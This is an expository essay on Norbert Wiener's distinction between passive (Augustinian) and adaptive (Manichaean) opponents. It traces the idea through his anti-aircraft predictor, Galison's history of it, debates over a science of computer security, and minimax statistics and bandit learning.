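# Wiener's Augustinian and Manichaean devils: passive nature and adaptive opponents

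## The physicist and the chess player: Wiener's distinction

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener used two figures, the Augustinian devil and the Manichaean devil, to distinguish two kinds of obstacle. An Augustinian devil is hard to understand but does not change its behaviour to defeat the person studying it. Wiener's standard example is the physical world as a physicist meets it. A Manichaean devil wants to win, and Wiener's standard example is an opponent at chess or poker. It bluffs, conceals its policy, and changes that policy once somebody begins to work it out. A policy is the rule by which a player, a machine or nature responds to each situation. The two devils appear in the 1954 revised edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book for general readers.

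Wiener (1894–1964) earned his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. According to The New York Review of Books, he made his reputation in pure mathematics with inventions such as the "Wiener measure", a rigorous way to treat the collective behaviour of wiggly curves, but unlike most pure mathematicians he did not think practical problems beneath him. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. In 1948 he gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and *The Human Use of Human Beings* is his popular account of it.

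### Disorder as a kind of evil

Wiener's theological distinction starts from physics. He took from the American physicist Willard Gibbs the view that physics deals with what will very probably happen, and he described entropy as the measure of that probability. A closed system drifts from less probable states to more probable ones. Orderly arrangements are rare among the possible ones, so the system drifts towards disorder. Living things and machines can reverse this locally for a while.

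Messages are subject to the same drift. An order relayed through many people tends to lose coherence and certainly doesn't gain any. Wiener's engineering example is the telephone line, where the current consists of separate electrons that produce a background noise no engineer can remove entirely. The remedy is to send the message with enough power that the noise does not drown it out.

Wiener figuratively called this random element in the world an evil, and in his preface he specified which sort he meant. For Augustine of Hippo, a theologian of the fourth and fifth centuries, evil is an incompleteness, a lack of good as darkness is a lack of light. The Manichaeans, followers of the third-century prophet Mani, whose religion Augustine had held as a young man, taught that evil is an independent power at war with the good. Entropy is an evil in Augustine's sense, since no one puts the noise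 on a telephone line to spoil the call.

### Two devils and the tactics they call for

In chapter II, *Progress and Entropy*, Wiener describes the scientist as playing a game against disorganisation and asks which of the two devils is the opponent. He writes that the difference between them will show in the tactics each one calls for, and he does not try to settle the question by metaphysics.

The Manichaean devil keeps his policy secret and changes it at any sign that we have begun to discover it, so a discovery about him holds only until he notices it. Discovering the Augustinian devil's policy may take everything we have, but the discovery remains valid because this devil "will not alter its policy on a matter already decided" merely to confuse us again. Wiener calls the Augustinian devil stupid and describes it as a measure of our own weakness.

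Wiener's two devils differ in whether their behaviour changes *because* someone has learned the old pattern. The distinction doesn't depend on difficulty, since quantum mechanics is harder to understand than most poker players. It doesn't depend on change alone either, since the weather changes by the hour regardless of what forecasters learn.

Bluffing is the Manichaean devil's characteristic move, and Wiener takes his account of it from John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The obvious purpose of betting heavily on weak cards in poker is to make the others fold. Bluffing also helps a player win more with strong cards. If she bets heavily only when her cards are strong, the others learn this and fold every time she does it, so her good hands earn almost nothing. An occasional bluff, even one the others discover, keeps them paying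 to see her cards. Bluffing therefore also hides her policy, which is useful only against opponents who are trying to learn it.

Wiener supports his claim that nature does not bluff with a remark by Einstein, which he gives in chapter II as "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean" and in chapter XI in German as well. He treats the remark as a statement about the foundations of scientific method. "The Lord" stands for the forces of nature, including those that people have attributed to the devil. A scientist who searches the universe for a power bent on confusing him is wasting his time. Nature may be very hard to decode, but it does not invent new ways of jamming the signal when the old ones fail.

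Wiener illustrates the distinction by comparing a research physicist with a chess player. The physicist can take as long as he needs, because nature does not change its behavior in response to his methods. A hundred failed experiments waste only effort, and the one that works stays valid, so his results depend on his best moments. The chess player faces an alert opponent ready to exploit any mistake, and a blunder on the fortieth move can lose the game despite thirty-nine good ones, so his results depend on his worst moments. Wiener admits that he may be prejudiced here, since he had managed to do effective work in science, while carelessness at critical moments kept ruining his chess.

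The comparison, though, conflates whether the opponent reacts with whether a mistake can be undone. The two go together in the laboratory and at the chessboard, but not in bridge building. Wind and river do not adapt to exploit a bridge's weak points, yet one bad calculation can bring it down, so the engineer's worst moment counts for as much as the chess player's. Someone facing an Augustinian opponent can therefore trust what they have already found out, but that alone does not make it safe to be careless.

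Wiener also thinks the physicist's habit of mind has drawbacks. Scientists come to regard their opponent as an honourable enemy. They need this attitude to do good science, but it makes them easy dupes for unprincipled people in war and politics. It also makes them hard for the public to understand, because most people worry far more about personal antagonists than about nature.

### What needless suspicion costs

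In chapter XI, "Language, Confusion, and Jam", Wiener rejects the argument that a prudent scientist should assume the worst about nature. According to that argument, a method that works against a malicious nature will surely work against an indifferent one.

Wiener begins from work on language by the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot and the linguist Roman Jakobson, who treated communication as a game in which speaker and listener are partners against the forces of confusion. Those forces include the ordinary difficulties of being understood and possibly people trying to jam the message. Wiener points out that von Neumann's game theory, taken strictly, fits only the jammers, because it assumes that both sides bluff and that each expects the other to have adopted the best policy available. Planning this way against ordinary noise spends effort on an opponent who doesn't exist, which Wiener compares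 to shadow-boxing with ghosts.

Wiener gives no figures, but a small game shows how large the waste can be. In each round, a listener tunes to one of two channels, A or B, and wins by choosing the one that carries the signal. The source uses A 70% of the time, at random. A listener who notices this and always chooses A wins 70% of the rounds, which is the best anyone can do against this source. If an opponent controls the source instead, he can learn the listener's habit and send everything on B, so that the listener wins nothing. The listener's defence is to toss a coin before each round. He then picks the right channel half the time, whichever one carries the signal, and the opponent gains nothing from knowing that he tosses coins.

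| Listener's policy | Wins against the fixed source | Wins against an opponent who has learned the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 70% | 0% |
| A in 70% of rounds, at random | 58% | 30% |
| A in 50% of rounds, at random | 50% | 50% |

Suspecting a fixed source lowers the listener's win rate by 20 percentage points and trusting a hostile one lowers it by 50, so the better policy depends on how likely the source is to be hostile. If the listener puts that chance at *m*, always choosing A wins 0.7 × (1 − *m*) of the rounds on average, while the coin wins 0.5 whatever *m* is. The two are equal when *m* is 2/7, or about 29%. Below that figure always choosing A does better, and a hedging policy like the one in the middle row falls between the two. On these numbers, the listener would do better to trust the source even if the chance of hostility were one in four, and Wiener thought the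 chance far smaller than that for inanimate nature.

The zero in the table is for an opponent who has finished learning. One who is still learning loses some rounds first, and a listener who keeps score may notice the change, because the fixed source would produce ten misses in a row only about six times in a million. A skilful opponent would avoid such a run by letting the listener win now and then, preferably when little was at stake.

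In Wiener's view, physicists do not face that problem. Experience has "pretty well convinced the working physicist" that nature does not actively resist interpretation. To be effective, he must therefore be naive, even deliberately so, and question the world as an honest man. A scientist who thought like a police detective would spend his time foiling tricks that no one was going to play and trailing suspects who would have answered a direct question. Wiener blamed the "detective-mindedness" of scientific administrators for the barrenness of much of the research of his day.

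He offers no evidence for that last charge, and his own career counts somewhat against it, since he did first-rate science while employed on military work. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to the 1989 reprint, recounts that Wiener developed his statistical theory of communication during the war, alongside his work on anti-aircraft fire. Wiener's complaint about secrecy is better supported. In an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947, he refused to send a wartime paper to a researcher working on guided missiles, and warned that wartime limits on communication between scientists would end in the death of science if they continued in peacetime. The warning is plausible because physicists rely on each other's results, and a rule meant to keep a discovery from an enemy also keeps it from colleagues.

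### The germ and the hysterical patient

Wiener limits his claim to inanimate nature and names two cases from medicine that complicate it. One is hysteria, a diagnosis still used in his day for symptoms without a physical cause. He writes that its manifestations often need an audience, which the patient often unconsciously intends to fool. The other is infectious disease. Just when medicine seems to have conquered a germ, the germ may mutate and show traits that at least appear deliberately planned to send the doctors back to the start. Wiener remarks that such things may annoy practitioners of the life sciences but need not concern the physicist.

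They deserve more attention than he gave them, because they separate two conditions that his definition combines. The Manichaean devil changes his policy when we discover it, and he does so on purpose. A population of bacteria meets only the first condition. A drug kills the susceptible cells, the resistant ones survive and multiply, and the drug stops working because doctors used it, though no bacterium intended anything. Wiener had the explanation available, since a few pages after the devils, in chapter II, he describes how Darwin's natural selection produces a pattern that looks purposeful though nobody designed it.

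If intention decides the matter, the germ is an Augustinian devil. But Wiener said that the two devils call for different tactics, and the tactics that work against germs are mostly those one would use against an enemy: using more than one weapon, keeping one in reserve, and expecting today's success to wear off. By this test, the germ is much closer to the Manichaean devil than Wiener's talk of malice suggests. The test by tactics is also more useful, because a doctor can apply it without knowing anything about motives. The hysterical patient is harder to classify. The patient's mind responds to the examiner, but the patient is unaware of the intention behind the response, and Wiener does not say whether an unconscious bluff counts as a bluff.

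### How the Augustinian view gives way

Chapter XI then turns from nature to politics. Wiener says the Augustinian position is hard to hold and breaks down under slight pressure into a covert Manichaeanism. He illustrates this with Milton's *Paradise Lost*. If God is omnipotent and the devil is merely one of his creatures, he says, the war in heaven is about as interesting as a professional wrestling match. To give the poem dignity, Milton had to let Satan believe he might win. Satan admits in his speeches that the fight is hopeless but acts as if it is worth fighting.

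This is thin evidence about scientists, since it concerns what a story needs. Wiener's argument about organisations is stronger. A religious order modelled on the military sees whatever it opposes as an independent army that could conceivably win. It considers stratagems fair against an insidious enemy, so it comes to value obedience and confessions of faith above intellectual honesty, and the people it trains this way make poor scientists. It matters little to Wiener whether the founder is Ignatius Loyola, who began the Jesuits, or Lenin. He reads Marx as an Augustinian who saw evil as a lack of perfection, but communism grew up amid conflict and postponed the reconciliation of opposites to a remote future. Wiener concludes that both the communist camp and many in the camp of the Church behave as Manichaeans in practice.

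When people cannot tell whether an event is the work of God or of Satan, they can seriously suspect one another of serving Satan, and witch-hunting becomes a significant activity. Wiener names as examples Lavrenti Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, and Senator Joseph McCarthy, who led the hunt for communists in the United States.

Wiener had used the military simile himself. Nemenyi (2023), in *Robot Makes Free*, an essay on Wiener's philosophy, quotes a letter of August 1933 in which Wiener wrote that scholars had enlisted "in the army whose enemy is ignorance", which is clearly an Augustinian enemy. Nemenyi takes the letter to show what Wiener believed before the war, and assigns information theory, which deals with noise, to the Augustinian side and cryptology, which deals with enemies who encipher and plant false messages, to the Manichaean side. That division is helpful, but Nemenyi's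 larger claim, that the world as Wiener came to see it is "a total, Manichean, cryptological state of conflict", is hard to reconcile with chapter XI, where Wiener mostly defends the physicist's trust in nature and treats the Manichaean outlook as a danger to it.

The political argument shows signs of when it was written. Nemenyi identifies the passage on Mandelbrot and Jakobson as an addition to the 1954 edition, and Beria fell from power only in 1953. The footnote just before the two devils in chapter II cites books from 1952 and 1953, so Wiener revised at least that page after 1950. This does not settle whether the first edition contained an earlier version of the devils. In the closing passage of the 1950 text, which Heims reprints, Wiener already attacks the Church, the Communist Party and American anti-communism together as "rigidities" that crush freedom of opinion, but he mentions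 neither devil there.

### A trust that induction cannot prove

Wiener ends the book by conceding that the physicist's confidence cannot be proved. Science requires faith that nature is subject to law. For all anyone knows, the world might at the next moment become like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that walk away, the hoops are soldiers who wander off, and the Queen changes the rules as she pleases. Observation cannot show that probability is a valid notion either. People act on induction, which is reasoning from past cases to new ones, but they cannot prove it, since any argument from its past success already uses it. Wiener says that Einstein's remark is a statement of faith. He adds that a faith adopted on orders is no faith, which is his last objection to governments that tell scientists what to believe.

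This is hard to reconcile with his earlier appeal to what experience has taught the working physicist. Experience can be evidence against a devil who changes the rules often enough for somebody to notice, but it is much weaker evidence against a more patient one. If such a devil had played fair in every experiment so far, physicists would have the same record they have now.

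## The enemy pilot: Galison's history of the idea

About a decade before the two devils appeared in print, Wiener worked on a machine to outguess the pilot of a German bomber. The historian of science Peter Galison argues that Wiener's later picture of human beings, and even of nature, grew out of that work. The project fits poorly with Wiener's distinction between the devils, because the pilot could change his habits whenever he liked, yet Wiener designed the machine as if the pilot would keep to them.

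### Aiming twenty seconds ahead

In September 1940, with German air raids on Britain at their peak, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his services. He soon began working on anti-aircraft fire. A shell needed up to 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, according to *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison 2003), an interview that shares its title with Galison's 1994 essay on Wiener. A gunner who aimed at the aircraft's present position would therefore miss, and even one who assumed it would keep flying straight would miss a pilot who weaved.

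A rough calculation shows how much harder it is to predict a plane's position twenty seconds ahead than two. Suppose a pilot begins a gentle turn with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, about a fifth of gravity. He moves about 4 metres off his original line in two seconds, 100 metres in ten and 400 metres in twenty. According to *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Mindell's (1996) history of control engineering between 1916 and 1945, a shell that burst more than about ten metres from its target was worthless.

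Wiener and a young engineer, Julian Bigelow, began work that December under a contract from the National Defense Research Committee, which Bush had founded. Their first design followed smooth curves well but oscillated violently at any sharp corner in the track. They then turned to a statistical design, in which radar would track the aircraft and an electrical network would work out how this pilot's movements over the last several seconds related to what he did next, such as how soon a swing to the left gave way to a swing to the right. The network would apply that pattern to his latest positions to forecast the next ones, and correct itself as new radar data showed his actual path.

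The record started empty for each new aircraft, and nobody needed to know what went on in the cockpit. If an aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds, it didn't matter whether the cause was a clumsy pilot, a design fault or the wind. Wiener treated the pilot and aircraft together as a black box, the engineers' term for a device they know only by its inputs and outputs.

He also needed a definition of the best forecast. Galison's 1994 essay, which a reader has excerpted at length on the annotation site Hypothesis (2022), explains it with ten flight paths that coincide up to a certain moment and then separate. The best forecast for two seconds later is the point in the sky with the smallest sum of squared distances to the ten aircraft at that time. That point is the average of their positions.

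Averaging works well when aircraft deviate slightly and at random, but poorly when pilots can choose which way to turn. If five of the ten aircraft break 100 metres to the left and five break 100 metres to the right, the average lies midway between them, where there is no aircraft, and every shell misses by 100 metres. A gunner who picked one side would be right half the time. Mindell criticises the squared-error measure on similar grounds, because it counts larger misses as worse, whereas a shell either bursts close enough or does no good.

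To collect data, Wiener and Bigelow had people chase a fast-moving target of light across a wall, using a control stick with a built-in lag to imitate an aircraft's slow response. Each operator behaved very consistently but quite differently from the others, so forecasting one person's movements from another's record worked rather badly. When Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated the predictor in July 1942, it forecast at most two seconds ahead. At one second its performance was uncanny. George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who tried it, recalled feeling as if his mind were being read. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who supervised the contract, joked about sawing through the table legs to look for hidden wires, but he could not decide whether he had seen "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

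### From the pilot to everybody else

Galison begins with the different pictures the Allies had of their enemies. In one, the enemy was subhuman, as when Allied soldiers and commanders spoke of the Japanese as vermin. In another, he was anonymous, like the inhabitants of a city far below a bomber. In the third, Wiener's, he was rational, active and out of reach, and so thoroughly merged with his machine that a gunner could treat him as a mechanism. Galison thinks this third picture is less well known than the other two but in many ways more enduring.

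Wiener then applied the same idea to his own side. An anti-aircraft gunner also takes time to move the controls after deciding to turn the gun, and the gun takes time to respond. Wiener could not remove the human element from the enemy's behaviour, so he looked for a single mechanical description of pilot, gunner and equipment. He described both men as servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to correct their own errors, as a thermostat does.

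Wiener then extended the idea to human beings in general. In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published a definition of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that one can interpret as directed at a goal, which applied equally to animals and machines. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected in 1950 that this would give a purpose to a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. Wiener and Rosenblueth conceded that even a loaded roulette wheel was purposeful, though only passively, and insisted that humans as objects of scientific enquiry do not differ from machines. In Galison's account, Wiener finally extended the idea to nature, which became a passive opponent, the Augustinian devil.

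Galison calls operations research, game theory and cybernetics the "Manichaean sciences" because each took shape around a calculating enemy. The label is his, not Wiener's. Operations research dealt with finding and sinking German submarines, game theory with two sides who each expect the other to play as well as possible, and cybernetics with anti-aircraft fire. At this point in the 1994 essay, Galison introduces the two devils as Wiener's way of classifying opponents. He returns to them near the end, when he discusses Wiener's view of nature.

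The label fits game theory best, since bluffing is part of the theory, and fits the predictor poorly. Galison compares Wiener's enemy to the players in von Neumann's theory, whom Wiener called perfectly intelligent and perfectly ruthless, and describes a world of moves and countermoves. But the predictor did not model what the pilot believed about the gun, so it was designed for a pilot who makes no countermoves.

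Other wartime mathematics went a little further in that direction. The paper *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* describes a theory of air combat that the British ballistics instructor L. B. C. Cunningham proposed in 1937. Cunningham complained that older theories of gunnery considered one side at a time "firing against a passive target", and he calculated the outcome when both sides shoot. Yet he took each side's tactics as given at the start, whereas an opponent is Manichaean in Wiener's sense only if he changes his tactics because of what he has learned.

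### When a pilot behaves like a process

Wiener's 1942 report on his method was called *The Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, and it is stationary if its statistical pattern stays the same. Assuming that a series is stationary is Augustinian, since finding the pattern does not change it.

Over a second or two, the assumption is reasonable for almost any pilot. A heavy aircraft cannot turn instantly and the pilot takes time to react, so he is mostly completing a movement he has already begun, whatever he knows about the guns below. Wiener added that people under stress tend to repeat their behavior. Over twenty seconds, however, the pilot has time to make a decision, and over several months his air force has time to change its training, so an opponent who is nearly Augustinian over two seconds can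 be Manichaean over longer periods.

The laboratory work could not have revealed this, because its subjects were using a control stick to try to keep up with a light and had no reason to be unpredictable. Their consistency is good evidence of how nerves and muscles respond under pressure, but we can learn little from it about how a pilot behaves when he knows that someone is using his habits to shoot him down.

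Better evidence comes from a rival device that was used in the war, the M-9 director, an electrical gun-aiming computer from Bell Laboratories. It aimed as if its target would hold a constant altitude, and it worked best against aircraft that flew straight and level. According to Mindell, enemy bomber crews quickly learned not to fly that way. In the Pacific, Japanese pilots exploited a different weakness by coming in low over the water, where tracking radars had trouble following them.

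In June 1944 Germany began to launch the V-1 flying bomb at London. The bomb had no pilot and flew just as the M-9's designers had assumed a target would, so in flight it was not a Manichaean opponent, although the Germans who launched it still were. Between 18 June and 17 July, guns with the M-9, automatic radar and shells that sensed when they were near a target shot down 343 V-1s, about 10% of those launched. From then until the end of August they shot down 1,286, or 34%. Part of the improvement came from moving the guns to the coast, where they could fire without endangering British fighters, and part probably came from American engineers who went from battery to battery tuning the equipment. The figures therefore don't isolate the benefit of facing a target that cannot learn, but they do show how well a fixed assumption can work while it remains true.

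Wiener's predictor was more flexible than the M-9 because it assumed no particular course and learned each pilot's own. A pilot who knew this could have exploited it by weaving steadily for ten seconds, until the network adjusted to his rhythm, and then breaking the rhythm as the guns fired. Galison gives a similar example of a Manichaean move, a feint to the left before a decisive move to the right. Wiener's machine never entered service, so no pilot tried the tactic against it.

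In his final report Wiener listed possible reasons for the failure: bad tracking, the restriction to ten seconds of past flight, and the enemy's considerable chance of changing his flight pattern, "whether voluntary or involuntary", while the shell was in the air. The predictor could not have distinguished a deliberate swerve from a gust of wind, though the two call for different remedies. Wiener thought the only hope was a much larger statistical base, with tens or hundreds of recorded tracks. More tracks would help with gusts and habits, and perhaps with standard evasive manoeuvres, but much less against a pilot who had worked out what the machine would predict. According to the 1994 essay, Wiener was convinced that the capacity to manoeuvre saved the enemy.

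### Galison's Augustinian enemy and Wiener's

In 2003, Najafi asked Galison how the two devils relate to his three enemies. Galison placed both within the third kind, the calculating enemy. He called the Augustinian devil an enemy "who simply calculates but who cannot change the rules". In *Pragmatism at War* (Galison 2001), he had described this devil as similar to the Manichaean one but unable to change the rules in mid-course.

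This differs from Wiener's account, in which the Augustinian devil calculates nothing. The word "rules" is also misleading, because the chess opponent is one of Wiener's standard examples of a Manichaean devil, and neither player can change the rules of chess. A chess player can change his policy, however, and Galison presumably means this, since he too uses chess as an example of Manichaean play.

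Galison's wording very well describes the pilot as Wiener modelled him, who was purposeful, skilled and tied to a fixed pattern. It describes nature less well. If we start from the pilot and take away his ability to adapt, nature looks like a weakened enemy. But Wiener, at least in his chapters on the devils, started from entropy and noise and warned scientists against seeing an enemy in them.

### Was it Wiener's idea, and was it the war's?

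Mindell objects that Galison and other historians centre the story on Wiener and neglect the engineers around him. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, an MIT engineer on the same committee, wrote to Weaver that they should study "the human being as a servo". Wiener first mentioned the human operator as a feedback element in the spring of 1942. By the time he toured military research sites late that year, the committee was already paying psychologists at several universities to study gun operators, and an engineer at Bell Laboratories had analysed the operator's eye, brain and muscles as part of a negative feedback loop. Wiener rarely cited the pre-war engineers who had published on feedback, and claimed credit for bringing servomechanisms into communication engineering. Mindell concludes that Wiener gave inspired expression to ideas that were already widespread.

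Wiener's contract ended in January 1943 because of administrators' comparison of prototypes, not because clever pilots, acting as Manichaean devils, had defeated his machine. On recorded flight tracks, his method did only marginally better than a far simpler one by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. By November 1942, Bigelow had concluded that the statistical method had no practical application to fire control at that time. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* gives the same broad reason, that Weaver's mathematicians chose work by what it could contribute with the time, data and people available.

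Mindell finds this explanation incomplete. Wiener's contracts made up less than a third of one percent of the committee's spending on fire control, and Weaver thought highly of the theory. Mindell wonders whether Wiener's politics, his Jewishness or his dislike of secrecy counted against him, but says the surviving documents do not confirm it. The technical result alone may have been enough for a committee in a hurry.

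A method designed to extract every statistical regularity barely beat a simple one, so the difficulty may have been that there was little regularity left to extract over the flight time of a shell. The evidence is thin, since the comparison used only two flight courses, and Wiener protested that it needed ten or a hundred.

Galison has a good reply to much of this. He doesn't need Wiener to have been first, because his subject is what the machine came to mean to Wiener and his readers. He also acknowledges the wider engineering culture, telling Najafi that thousands of engineers and scientists had worked with black boxes and feedback during the war, and so understood Wiener at once. Hazen's letter supports Galison's case, since Hazen was working on anti-aircraft guns too. The pre-war history is harder for Galison to accommodate, because Bell Laboratories developed much of its feedback theory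 for telephone amplifiers, where the opponent was noise. He grants that cybernetics did not follow from the war by logical necessity, and says that as a historian he would never claim events had to happen as they did.

Galison's argument is weakest where it moves from the enemy pilot to nature. In 1933, seven years before he worked on the predictor, Wiener was already describing scholars as an army whose enemy is ignorance, and he took his account of disorder from Gibbs's physics. The war may still have strengthened his habit of describing science as a fight against an enemy. He continued to describe it as a game against a devil even while he insisted that nature was not trying to win.

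## Computer security and machine learning: planning for chance or for an attacker

Attackers can read computer security researchers' papers, learn how a defence works, and may change their methods in response. An opponent who chooses his next move after learning something about our method is called an adaptive adversary. Galison's *Augustinian and Manichaean Science*, a talk for security researchers, took its title from Wiener's two devils. It was probably the keynote Galison gave on 29 November 2012 at the first Science of Security meeting of the US National Security Agency, although the NSA's *2012 Science of Security Community Meeting Agenda* (2012) lists that keynote as "How Does Science Advance?". For security researchers, Wiener's distinction raises the awkward question of whether there can be a science of a Manichaean devil if a discovery about him holds only until he notices it.

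### Do opponents excuse security from science?

Dan Geer, the security chief of the CIA's venture-capital firm In-Q-Tel, told a meeting of researchers that "sentient opponents" may set computer security apart from all other fields (Geer 2015, *T.S. Kuhn Revisited*). He said that physicists, chemists and even economists have no such opponents. He suspected that truths about security don't last long enough for anyone to explore them fully. Economics is a doubtful example, since traders who learn of a reliable pattern in share prices will trade on it until it disappears. Geer also allowed that the real difference might be the speed of technical change, with opponents as its fastest-moving part.

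The computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic (2012) wrote in *3 Dubious Concepts in Science of Security* that "Every security claim has a lifetime," and a short one need not disqualify the claim. He compared security to science, which offers ways to improve theories but no permanent laws. Newton's law of gravitation, he noted, stood for several hundred years before astronomers observed a slight error in the motion of Mercury.

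The comparison leaves out the difference that mattered to Wiener, which is whether the opponent adapts. Mercury's orbit did not change in response to Newton's theory. A security claim can fail as Newton's theory did, when an attacker finds a flaw that the program had all along, or because the attacker saw how defenders were catching him and changed his behaviour. Only in the second case is the opponent Manichaean. The roles are reversed for the attacker, who faces a program that stays the same until the defender notices him and repairs the flaw.

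In 2017 two groups of researchers asked whether security can be a science. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot reject the argument that security should be exempt from scientific standards because attackers adapt. They acknowledge that bridge builders, who also face hostile conditions, don't have this problem, since nature does not invent new kinds of storm when bridges improve. But they argue that no definition of science requires an unchanging subject, and that biologists test hypotheses about pathogens even though pathogens evolve. They say that anyone who thinks the scientific method is unsuitable for security should propose a better one, and remark that unscientific fields commonly claim to be unique.

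Their best evidence concerns passwords. In 1978 two computer scientists recommended adding digits and special characters, assuming that users would then choose random-looking strings. Organisations widely adopted the rule, but hardly anyone checked the assumption for three decades, and later measurements showed that it was wrong. The assumption was about users, who want something easy to remember and have no wish to mislead researchers, so researchers could have tested it by ordinary measurement despite the existence of attackers.

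A single break shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attacker's next attack may be new. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a given precaution is necessary. Herley and van Oorschot point out that people can easily argue for adding precautions but have no way to argue for removing one, so precautions accumulate. Wiener's warning about imaginary tricks applies here too, although some attackers' tricks are real.

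The other group thinks security is already a science. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, criticise Herley and van Oorschot for relying on an outdated philosophy in which science advances mainly by refuting general statements. They prefer "structured observations", which include case studies as well as experiments, and they want researchers to look for the mechanisms behind what they observe. They answer five common complaints, for example that security has no laws of nature and that its experiments are impossible to reproduce, but none of the five is about adversaries.

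Their reply about rapid change comes closest to addressing Geer's worry. An analyst can run a piece of malicious software in isolation, record the internet addresses it tries to contact and publish them for others to block, all within 15 minutes. The addresses may soon be useless, but their useful life is in proportion to the work of finding them. This is a fair answer wherever defenders learn faster than attackers change. But a list of addresses falls well short of a general theory, and attackers can use the published list to see which addresses to abandon.

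Both groups would hold security to ordinary standards of evidence. I think they are right, because an adversary affects how long a finding remains true far more than how researchers should test it.

 A careful study of attackers would say when its authors collected the data and what the attackers knew at the time.

### Three backups and one shared flaw

Engineers should also design differently for chance failures than for attackers. In *A Rubicon*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Geer argues that redundancy is the straightforward remedy when machines wear out but adds to the risk against a thinking opponent, because it copies the weakness the opponent exploits.

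Suppose a firm keeps three backups of its records, and each fails independently 1 time in 100. All three fail together 1 time in a million. Now suppose the backups run the same software, and an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a flaw in it that lets him destroy all three. The firm then loses everything 1 time in 100, ten thousand times as often as when the backups fail independently. Adding more backups that run the same software would not reduce this risk.

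Storing copies at three sites makes accidental loss very unlikely, but it also makes the firm's confidential records easier to steal. If a thief has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking into each site, independently of the others, he obtains at least one copy about 3% of the time, compared with 1% when there is only one site.

Geer's remedy is diversity, meaning several mechanisms that do the same job but don't fail in the same way. An attacker who wants to destroy three different backup systems needs three different flaws, and if finding one doesn't help him find the next, his chance falls back to 1 in a million. Diversity doesn't help against the thief, who needs only one copy and can pick the weakest system.

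Geer's contrast between random faults and opponents is a little too simple, because redundancy protects against random faults only when the failures are independent. If all three backups are in one building with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down accidentally, the chance of losing all three is at least 1 in 1,000, not 1 in a million. An attacker, unlike chance, deliberately looks for whatever the copies have in common.

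Defenders can't list every weakness an attacker might look for. Schneider (2011), in *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity*, notes that defenders with limited resources usually prepare for attacks they know about, so new kinds are likely to succeed. Schneider would rather build systems whose security follows from first principles, and he regards cryptography as close to the science he wants. A typical cryptographic proof covers every attacker who has a stated amount of computing power and a stated kind of access, so cunning gives an attacker within those limits no advantage.

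The limits of a security proof are the natural place to attack. Herley and van Oorschot describe how researchers broke a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that others had proved secure. The proof had ignored differences in how real programs report errors, and those differences leaked small amounts of the hidden text.

### Treating nature as an opponent on purpose

Statisticians use the same kind of guarantee against nature, and their reasons are the strongest reply to Wiener's complaint about needless suspicion. In the 1940s Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, recast statistics as a game in which nature chooses the true state of the world, the statistician chooses a rule for turning data into decisions, and a wrong decision brings a loss. Each rule has an average loss in each possible state. The minimax rule is the one whose largest average loss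 is smallest.

In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald acknowledged the obvious objection that nature can hardly want the statistician to lose. He thought it not unreasonable to act as if it did, since the statistician doesn't know which state nature has chosen. His pessimism is therefore a way of coping with ignorance and doesn't require believing in a devil. It also yields a guarantee that holds whatever the true state is, and the statistician doesn't have to guess how probable each state is.

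A standard textbook example shows the drawback of the guarantee. A statistician tosses a bent coin 100 times to estimate its chance of landing heads, and his loss is the square of his error. The usual estimate is the proportion of heads. The minimax estimate adds five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails before taking the proportion, so ten heads in 100 tosses give 15/110, or 13.6%, instead of 10%. The table gives the typical error of each method (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points.

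| True chance of heads | Error of the usual estimate | Error of the minimax estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The minimax estimate is more accurate than the usual one only when the true chance lies between about 29% and 71%, and then by at most half a percentage point. For a rare event, its error is more than four times as large. An opponent trying to make the statistician's error large would choose a chance near 50%, where the usual estimate is least accurate, but someone counting a drug's side effects has no reason to expect one there. Wald's argument is stronger when the statistician knows nothing about the state of nature, or when the worst loss would ruin him, than when he has a fair idea of that state.

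The statistician Leonard Savage, who reviewed Wald's book in 1951, thought plain minimax too pessimistic. He proposed counting only the loss that a better choice would have avoided. By this measure, a farmer who loses his crop in a drought that would have killed any crop has nothing to regret, even though he has lost a lot.

### The price of caution over many rounds

Learning theory uses a similar idea to calculate how much a learner loses by being cautious. In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, a gambler plays one of several machines each round and sees only what that machine pays. His regret after *T* rounds is the total that the best single machine would have paid him, minus what he won.

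If each machine pays out at random with fixed odds, the gambler can try them all, favour the one that seems best, and return to the others now and then in case he was unlucky with them. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that his regret need only grow in proportion to log *T*. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire, in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), let an adversary set the payouts instead. They found a strategy whose regret grows in proportion to the square root of *T*, and no strategy can guarantee a slower rate. Like the listener with two channels, the gambler has to choose partly at random, so that the adversary cannot predict his choices.

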